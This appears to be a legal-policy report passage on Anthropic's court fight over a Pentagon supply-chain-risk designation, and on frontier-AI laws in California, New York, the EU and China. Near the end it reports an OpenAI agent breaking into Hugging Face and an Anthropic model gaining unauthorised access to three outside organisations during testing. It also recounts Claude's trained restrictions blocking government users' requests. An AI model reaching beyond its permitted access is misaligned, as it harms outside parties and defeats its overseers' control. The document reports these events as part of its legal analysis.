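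Exclusion is a much stronger measure than a refusal to buy, as Anthropic's case shows. Its main Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company estimated that the full set of measures against it would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, because many of its private customers also sell to the government.

Whether a measure is a purchasing decision or a punishment depends partly on how far it reaches and why officials adopted it. A military that wants to protect its own systems has no obvious need to stop a contractor from using a product in unrelated commercial work. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment limits the government's power to end a contract in retaliation for the contractor's criticism. Courts give officials more leeway when they act as buyers than when they make rules for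 the public, but even an ordinary refusal to renew a contract can be illegal if officials are retaliating for speech.

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the company and the Pentagon began negotiating over putting Claude on a new military platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

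The company's reasons were partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered several times to help the military move to another supplier if it disagreed.

The Pentagon held that Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and that a private company should not add its own rules. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Hegseth objected that this would give a vendor a veto over military operations, and said other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Thayer (2026) makes the same case in *AFPI Responds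 to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He argues that the military can't be sure what it can rely on if a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of an essential system.

A commander could reasonably refuse to depend on a phone call to Anthropic. That is a good reason to switch suppliers, which Anthropic had offered to make easy, but a weaker reason to stop other companies from using Claude.

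### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because together they treated Claude as both essential to national security and a danger to it. It is also doubtful whether the Act lets the president rewrite a company's terms of sale. Hegseth did not invoke the Act, so no court had to decide.

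Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. In a later post, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and declared that no military contractor, supplier or partner could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company.

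The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memorandum on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "we are very close here".

The posts had large effects before any court intervened. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the posts meant. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration.

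### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March, because Hegseth had used two statutes and Congress sends challenges under them to different courts.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | The Pentagon's national security systems | Information technology that federal agencies buy or use |
| The risk it covers | That "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | That "any person may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
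| Warning to the supplier | The statute does not require it | Required beforehand, unless national security makes the matter urgent |
| Which court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | Judge Lin blocked the measures on 26 March | The judges refused to suspend the exclusion on 8 April |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, 25 September |

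Both statutes require a written finding that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. They define risk differently, and the difference turned out to matter. Section 3252 requires a risk that an "adversary" may subvert a product. Section 4713 is broader because it covers "any person" who may manipulate a product, and "manipulate" is a looser term than "subvert".

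The California case was also broader than the Washington case, which concerned only the exclusion under section 4713. In California, Anthropic challenged the designation under section 3252, Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on doing business with the company.

### Why Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic

Lin decided the case without a trial because the two sides did not dispute the important facts. On the First Amendment claim, she held that Amodei's public arguments about military AI were protected speech, even though they concerned a contract. She cited *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court rejected the idea that officials can avoid the First Amendment by targeting a speaker's business relationships.

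Lin then considered whether that speech had motivated the measures. Hegseth had complained in his post of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the government praised the company and gave it high security clearances. Nothing in the record mentioned a supply chain risk until the quarrel became public. The burden therefore shifted to the government to prove that it would have taken the same measures without the criticism, and Lin found that it had not proved this.

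Lin also held that the government had violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. The designation damaged Anthropic's reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work, so the government should have warned the company first and let it respond. She relied heavily on *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, in which the D.C. Circuit had held nine days earlier that the Pentagon must normally give notice before it labels a business a "Chinese military company".

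A warning would have been useful in this case. Michael mainly feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The company's undisputed evidence showed that it could not access a model once the military had deployed it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also tested each new version before approving it. The government later dropped the claim about remote control and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future model.

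On the statute, Lin found several faults:

- The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.
- Section 3252 is aimed at covert attacks, so a supplier that openly insists on a contract term does not become an adversary.
- Hegseth stated that milder measures were unavailable, but nothing showed that he had considered any, and his notices to Congress lacked the discussion that the statute requires.
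- The Pentagon's own rules call for a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead.
- The stated reasons looked like a pretext, since officials produced them within days of Hegseth's order and kept pursuing a deal.

She also ruled against the Treasury, the State Department and six other civilian agencies that had issued orders to carry out Trump's ban. Lawfare, a site on national security law, had pointed out that a government-wide exclusion would require notice to the company, followed by orders from the homeland security secretary and the director of national intelligence as well as from Hegseth.

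Anthropic lost one claim. It had argued, much as the steelmakers did in *Youngstown*, that Trump had no constitutional or statutory power to order every agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Lin found that the company had not shown this clearly enough. A president apparently has considerable freedom to tell agencies what to buy, provided the purpose is not to punish speech.

Lin cancelled the designation and decided that a permanent injunction was appropriate. Neither step requires the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. She wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and Anthropic had never argued otherwise.

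### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

The judges in Washington were more cautious from the beginning. In April they refused to suspend the exclusion. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao worried about the technology itself. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling it "a fundamental black box".

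In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had ample support for finding a risk, in a majority opinion written by Judge Katsas and joined by Judge Rao. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The company and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. The Pentagon therefore could not be sure that Claude would work as it needed.

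Lin had considered two similar incidents and gave them little weight. In one, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention got refusals because they were using the standard commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. In the other, an unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a software supplier about an operation. Before the blacklisting, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in that operation.

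The courts were partly answering different questions. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a system and found none. Katsas required only a risk that the company's openly declared restrictions would keep Claude from working as the military intended. Both could be right about the facts, so the main dispute is whether Congress meant section 4713 to cover restrictions that a supplier announces in advance.

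Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying the statute did not authorise the exclusion. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it was worried about. That criticism has some merit, because the words around "manipulate" in the statute describe sabotage, malicious functions and theft of data. But Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after using "adversary" in the earlier law, and courts normally assume that a change in wording reflects a change in meaning.

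The two rulings conflict more directly on speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the majority's reasoning. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he found no causal connection between the advocacy and the exclusion. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, but the Pentagon still awarded it a contract in July 2025. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026, and it acted only after he finally refused the clause.

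The timing doesn't show whether the government was responding to Amodei's refusal of the clause or to his criticism of it, since both came in the same public statement on 26 February. Judge Lin took Hegseth's language as direct evidence of his motive, while Judge Katsas thought that such rhetoric rarely helps a court decide whether an action is lawful. The breadth of the measures is probably better evidence than the timing or the language. A contract dispute could easily explain excluding Anthropic from the Pentagon's own supply chain, but it is hard to explain a ban on all business with the company that way.

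Katsas also rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then let it contest the decision. Section 4713 allows notice after the event in urgent cases. The urgency is open to question, given that the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months.

### Where the exclusion stands

The Pentagon can now refuse contracts with Anthropic and bar its contractors from using Anthropic on department work. Lin's decision still protects Anthropic from the wider ban on business with military contractors and from Trump's order to civilian agencies. The government had appealed her March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

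On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, preferably with all its active judges. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, so the September decision may not be final.

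Contractors may avoid Claude even where the law allows it, and one with a large military business may well decide that keeping a single AI supplier is not worth the risk to that business. In the California case, government lawyers said that the designation under section 3252 would not stop a military contractor from using Claude for other customers, or even from using it under a general licence to write software for a national security system (Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation*). Yet after the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*).

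### What carries over to testing access

The financial pressure would work the same way whatever officials wanted from a developer. A company that refused to submit a model for testing could lose customers who fear for their own government contracts, even if the company sold nothing to the government.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also extend to testing. If the Pentagon made early access a condition of its AI contracts and a developer refused, officials could describe the refusal as a business disagreement rather than speech. They could also argue that an untested model might not work as intended, which would appeal to judges who already regard AI as a black box. Under the ruling, they would not have to show that the developer meant harm.

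Lin's reasoning would also help such a developer less than it helped Anthropic. She dismissed the fear of sabotage partly because the military had tested every version of Claude before using it. A company that refused all testing could not point to such tests.

However, the access scheme concerns models that have not yet been released to the public. A developer could decline early access and still let the Pentagon test any model the Pentagon wanted to buy. The Pentagon would then struggle to show that excluding the developer was necessary, because testing before purchase would clearly be a less intrusive measure. A supply chain designation also works poorly against a company whose products are not in the Pentagon's supply chain.

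A developer could also challenge a demand for access to its other models under *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013). In that case, the Supreme Court held that the government may attach conditions that define what its money pays for, but may not use the money to control what recipients say elsewhere. A developer could not count on this rule, because giving testers access to a model is not obviously speech. The rule would be more useful to the developer if the contract also restricted what it could publish about the tests.

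How a developer refuses may also matter. One that declines quietly has mainly a contract dispute, but one that also explains its objections in public is engaging in protected speech and may have a retaliation claim if officials then punish it. Publicity does not guarantee protection, since Anthropic refused publicly and persuaded only one of the two courts.

### When a request becomes coercion

Officials may criticise a company, argue with it and ask it for favours. The First Amendment prohibits them from using threats to suppress speech, including threats with no formal legal effect.

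The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done. The commission had no power to ban a book or punish anyone, but one distributor stopped selling the listed titles. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, because people do not lightly ignore an official's thinly veiled threat to have them prosecuted.

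*NRA v. Vullo* applied the same principle to a regulator with much more power. Maria Vullo supervised insurance companies in New York. According to the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group, she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in their unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the NRA's suit to continue. It asked whether her conduct, seen in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress the group's speech. The Court considered four factors that lower courts had used, none of which is decisive alone:

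- the official's choice of words and tone;
- whether the official has power over the person who receives the message;
- whether that person understood it as a threat;
- whether the official mentioned harmful consequences.

*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month later, shows how hard it can be to get a court to apply this test. Two states and five social media users sued, alleging that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court ruled six to three that they lacked standing, the personal stake needed to sue. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts, so the claimants could not show that officials had caused particular removals. They also had to show a substantial risk that officials would soon cause more removals, because they wanted an order covering future conduct.

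A developer that receives a threat directly is in a better position than those users, because it knows what the official asked for and why it changed its plans. *Murthy* is a much bigger obstacle for customers or researchers who object when a developer delays a model, because the developer may have had its own commercial or safety reasons.

### An official who mentions the developer's contracts

If a Pentagon official calls a developer three days before a launch and asks it to wait 30 days, the legal position depends heavily on what else the official says.

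| What the official adds | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Testers found a serious flaw, and agencies need time to protect their systems | Lawful persuasion |
| The Pentagon will not buy this model until it has tested it | An ordinary purchasing decision |
| The Pentagon happens to be reviewing the developer's $50 million contract | Possibly a veiled threat, depending on the context |
| The Pentagon will cancel that contract unless the launch moves | A clear threat, but a First Amendment claim only if the delay suppresses protected speech |
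| The contract depends on the developer ending its public criticism of government testing | A strong First Amendment claim |

The remark about a contract review is the hardest to judge. It contains no explicit threat, and the review might be routine. A court would want to know whether the official had any influence over the contract. A scientist at CAISI has none, so the same words would be far less alarming from one. The developer's case would also be stronger if managers had written down at the time that they took the remark as a threat, or if the official could not explain what the contract had to do with the launch.

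The developer would have to prove both that the official made a threat and that the official was targeting speech. Some courts have treated computer code as protected speech, but whether releasing a trained model counts is unsettled. The government would argue that its concern was what the model could do, not any idea the model expressed. Anthropic avoided this difficulty because its claim rested on Amodei's public arguments. A developer that had made no such arguments would have to rely on the law of government contracts. That law usually lets an agency end a contract for its own convenience if it pays the costs incurred so far, so the agency could often carry out its threat lawfully.

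A developer with a good claim might still get little from it. Congress lets people sue state officials, such as Vullo, for damages when they violate constitutional rights, though a federal appeals court held in 2025 that she was immune. No such statute covers federal officials, and the Supreme Court refused in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) to allow damages claims against them for retaliation over speech. The developer would therefore need a court order while the threat still mattered. Lin issued her injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is fast for a federal court, but more than half of a 30-day delay would have passed by then.

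## What binding laws in California, New York and the European Union add

A developer that gets a demand from the Pentagon has to guess what officials may lawfully do if it refuses. A statute removes much of that guesswork by specifying who has a duty and the penalty for breaching it. California, New York and the European Union have all passed statutes for frontier models. The two state laws require developers to publish and report a good deal of information, but give officials no right to examine a model. The European law gives that right, although it is doubtful whether the European Commission can use it before a model's release.

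### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The enacted text, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Biden's order. The count includes any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates, and owes most of the duties:

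- It must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.
- When it deploys a new model, or earlier, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part.
- It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months.
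- It must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision, or a model that escapes control.

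Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, and must publish a basic report on each model that includes details such as its release date and intended uses. SB 53 also protects staff who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand further documents, test a model or delay a release. These limits were deliberate. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a much broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and a California State Assembly analysis described SB 53, its successor, as taking a "very light-touch approach".

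### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does not apply until 1 January 2027. According to Pozza, Scott and White, writing for the law firm Wiley, the legislature passed the bill in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes, and she signed the amendments containing those changes on 27 March 2026.

The amendments replaced almost the whole law. The June 2025 version would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Neither state's law now contains that ban. Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the amendments aligned it with California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes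 AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the deal lowered the fines and left out third-party audits and whistleblower protections.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) therefore repeats most of SB 53, including the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, but is stricter in a few places. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

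New York also creates a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services, which can write rules requiring more reporting, for example on what a developer learned after an incident. This power covers information, so it would be hard to extend to a right to test models.

One New York provision looks a little like licensing. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement names the company's main owners and contacts and must be renewed every two years. But the Act doesn't let the office reject a statement because a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, so a company that ignored the requirement for a year would owe $365,000 plus its unpaid share of the costs.

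### How the state laws affect voluntary access

Both laws turn some voluntary promises into legal duties, because a large developer must comply with its own framework. Suppose a company writes in its framework that CAISI will get every new frontier model 30 days before release. Under Executive Order 14409 it could break that promise without penalty, but in California the attorney general could sue it for up to $1 million. The company can avoid this risk by leaving the promise out, or by deleting it and publishing its reasons within 30 days. The laws may therefore discourage the specific promises that would be worth enforcing. They also let developers write vague ones, as OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over an "ambiguous" framework showed.

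The reports on new models could make it easier to spot when a company refuses to give testers access. A large developer has to summarise how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing a model's catastrophic risks. Government testers probably count as third parties, so a company that gave no outside evaluator access would have to say so. It may redact details to protect national security, but generally has to describe what it redacted and why. British parliamentarians wanted a similar disclosure from Google in 2025.

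When a developer must publish its report depends on the definition of "deploy". Giving a model to someone mainly to evaluate it does not count, so a developer can give one to CAISI without having to publish anything. Giving it to a bank that will use it to find flaws in the bank's own software probably does count. If so, a developer in the federal access scheme would have to publish its report when the trusted partners get the model, which could be weeks before general release.

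California and New York can also accept a federal standard for reporting incidents in place of their own, even if that standard is only a guidance document. A developer that chooses this route violates state law if it fails to meet the federal standard, so a voluntary federal standard could carry a penalty of $1 million or more. However, the provision does not cover model access, and the rest of both laws will remain in force only if federal attempts to displace them fail.

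### The European Commission's four powers

The EU AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model falls in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the Commission can add others. The rules apply to any company that puts such a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Most of this information goes to regulators, whereas the American state laws require developers to publish more of it.

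These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and to use formal powers where these are not enough.

Under Article 91, the Commission may request the records a developer must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*, part of an online edition of the Act that includes the July 2026 amendments. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the whole system, because the AI Office can hardly judge compliance without reliable information about what a model can do.

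Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, it may do so when the documents are not enough to assess compliance or when it is investigating systemic risks. An alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, is the typical trigger for an investigation. The panel can issue one by simple majority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission can then request access to the model, including its source code.

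In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out what that access can involve. It may include the model's weights, the infrastructure that runs it, and any level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The developer may not impose limits that seriously hamper the evaluation, and the Commission can make it switch off logging so that it cannot watch what the evaluators are doing. An outside expert who carries out an evaluation must be independent of the developer, and the Commission checks for contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months.

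This is far more than American officials get under Executive Order 14409. The European regulation also sets no maximum number of days for access, although the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation.

If the European Commission finds a problem, Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets it request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also make commitments that the developer offers during talks binding, which gives the EU a way to turn voluntary pledges into enforceable duties.

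Under *Article 101*, the European Commission may fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the developer intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers, refuses access to a model or fails to carry out a measure under Article 93.

Fining a developer takes time because the Commission must first send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can see much of the evidence, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In an emergency, however, the July regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens such a case. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and the Commission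 must have made an initial finding that the developer has broken the Act.

The European procedure is slower than the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026, but it protects a company much more and is close to the statutory process Anthropic said it would support.

The Digital Omnibus did not change these four articles. This package of amendments, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates to 27 July 2026, mainly postponed rules for other kinds of AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it also gave the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot, and clarified the office's powers to inspect those systems.

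### Whether Europe can test a model before release

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who has most of the duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates |
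| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Without undue delay |
| Who can demand more information | Nobody, under the Act itself | The new office, by making rules | The Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
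| Government access to the model | No | No | Yes |
| Access before release | No | No | Uncertain |

The last entry for Europe is uncertain because the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A developer could argue that the Commission has no authority to examine a model still in development. The Act also defines a provider partly as someone who places a model on the market, which a company with an unreleased model may not yet have done.

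The Commission also has arguments that it can act before a model is on the market, though no court has settled the question. A developer must notify the Commission on learning that a model in development will fall into the most advanced group, and that early warning would be of little use if officials could not act on it. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run. The power to keep a model off the market would also be of limited use if it applied only to models already on sale.

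The procedure in Article 92 would make early testing difficult even if the Commission won that argument. In a compliance case, officials first have to ask for documents and find them insufficient. They must then consult the member states' board, adopt a decision that specifies the access they want, and give the developer time to provide it. The Act doesn't require the developer to delay a release in the meantime. The power is therefore better suited to checking a model after release than to catching a problem shortly before it.

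That still has some value, because the Commission can ask a provider to change or withdraw a closed model. It has much less value for a model whose weights anyone could download, since a recall cannot remove copies already downloaded.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler draws on his work representing developers to contrast the requests with the very cooperative supervision of the previous year. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told the news site Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

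Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that, according to Virkkunen, some developers received no request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. That gives companies a reason to cooperate informally, but doing so did not spare OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews report, recounts that both had volunteered documents about incidents in the summer, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent requests. An OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

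The Act may not cover this case. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the law applies to a model that escapes during testing, and lawyers cited by Constantin say that the exclusion for research puts testing outside the law. But the exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and the European Commission might reply that a test stopped being purely internal when the model broke into somebody else's servers. That argument has some force, but neither company meant to test its model there. The Commission called a special meeting of its *AI Scientific Panel* on 9 October about incidents involving loss of control.

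European officials have also obtained access to frontier models, but apparently by negotiation. In spring 2026 Anthropic offered its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Asked about the EU's capacity to supervise such models, Virkkunen said access would become mandatory "where necessary" from August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. ENISA confirmed access to the newer Mythos 5 only on 10 September, three months after selected partners had received it, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

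A Commission spokesman attributed ENISA's access to Mythos to "constructive engagement with Anthropic", according to *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), an AFP story in The New Indian Express. He said ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. ENISA is not the AI Office, and nothing in these reports suggests the Commission used Article 92. Britain's institute, which has no statutory power, had helped test Fable 5, a model closely related to Mythos, before its launch.

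The European law may have made a difference despite the delay. For most of those three months the Commission could not yet compel anyone, and the American export controls and Anthropic's later talks with Washington had held up foreign access. ENISA got access less than six weeks after the Commission's powers began, and the prospect of a formal demand may have helped. But a company facing both a European demand and an American prohibition would have to break one government's rules.

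By early December the Commission did not appear to have formally demanded access to any model or fined a developer under these rules.

### A voluntary code inside a binding law

The EU also has a voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers that don't sign it must still meet the AI Act's duties.

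Signing mainly saves a developer from devising its own way to prove that it complies. The safety chapter turns the Act's general duties into steps: write a risk framework, assess each model against it, and send the AI Office a report by the time the model reaches the market. It also calls for independent evaluators in many cases, which gives outsiders, though not the government, access to a model before release. The Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. It also warned in its guidelines that companies that don't sign might face more requests for information and for access to their models.

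The European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed the code. When it opened for signature in summer 2025, Meta was the most prominent company to refuse. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The first list of signatories included none of the large Chinese developers.

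Refusing to sign the code did not exempt Meta from anything in the Act. A company that has a systemic-risk model and does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, and it faces the same maximum fine as companies that signed. The same applies to xAI for transparency and copyright. Mätzler infers from the first requests that the AI Office expects developers either to sign the code or to comply with all three chapters in another way.

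This arrangement resembles the American crop consultations more than the White House pledges. A developer that doesn't sign the code still has a legal duty to meet, so signing visibly lowers its risk. The code is also public, so a company can read it before deciding. The framework under Executive Order 14409 is neither backed by a legal duty nor public.

### Compulsory assessment in China

China does require a check before release. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, officials review the filing and test the model with questions before the service can open. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process. A 2024 technical standard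 tells developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions. Its list of 31 risks is largely about content, starting with threats to the state and to "socialist core values". The measures do not apply to a model that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China. The system shows that a government can review many models before release, but it was built mostly to control what models say, and a service could pass even if its model were very good at breaking into computers.

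### What a fine costs a company with $30 billion in revenue

Suppose a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue releases a model without the required risk report, ignores its own framework and then fails to report a critical incident. The attorney general in California or New York could treat these as three violations. In New York, the maximum penalty would be $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other two, if the court counts them as later violations. That is $7 million in total, compared with revenue of about $82 million a day. In Europe, comparable failures could bring a fine of up to 3% of turnover, or $900 million, assuming the Commission deals with them in a single decision.

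| Law | Maximum for one violation | Maximum for all three | Time the company needs to earn the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $3 million | 53 minutes |
| RAISE Act | $1 million | $7 million | About 2 hours |
| EU AI Act | $900 million | $900 million | About 11 days |

None of the laws requires a developer to wait a fixed number of days before releasing a model. But a company might need another month to finish its risk assessment properly, and the lost revenue could tempt it to skip the work. If the new model would raise revenue by 10%, an assumption made only for this example, each day of delay would cost about $8.2 million, or about $247 million over 30 days. The actual loss would be smaller if customers waited for the model, and larger if they switched permanently to a rival.

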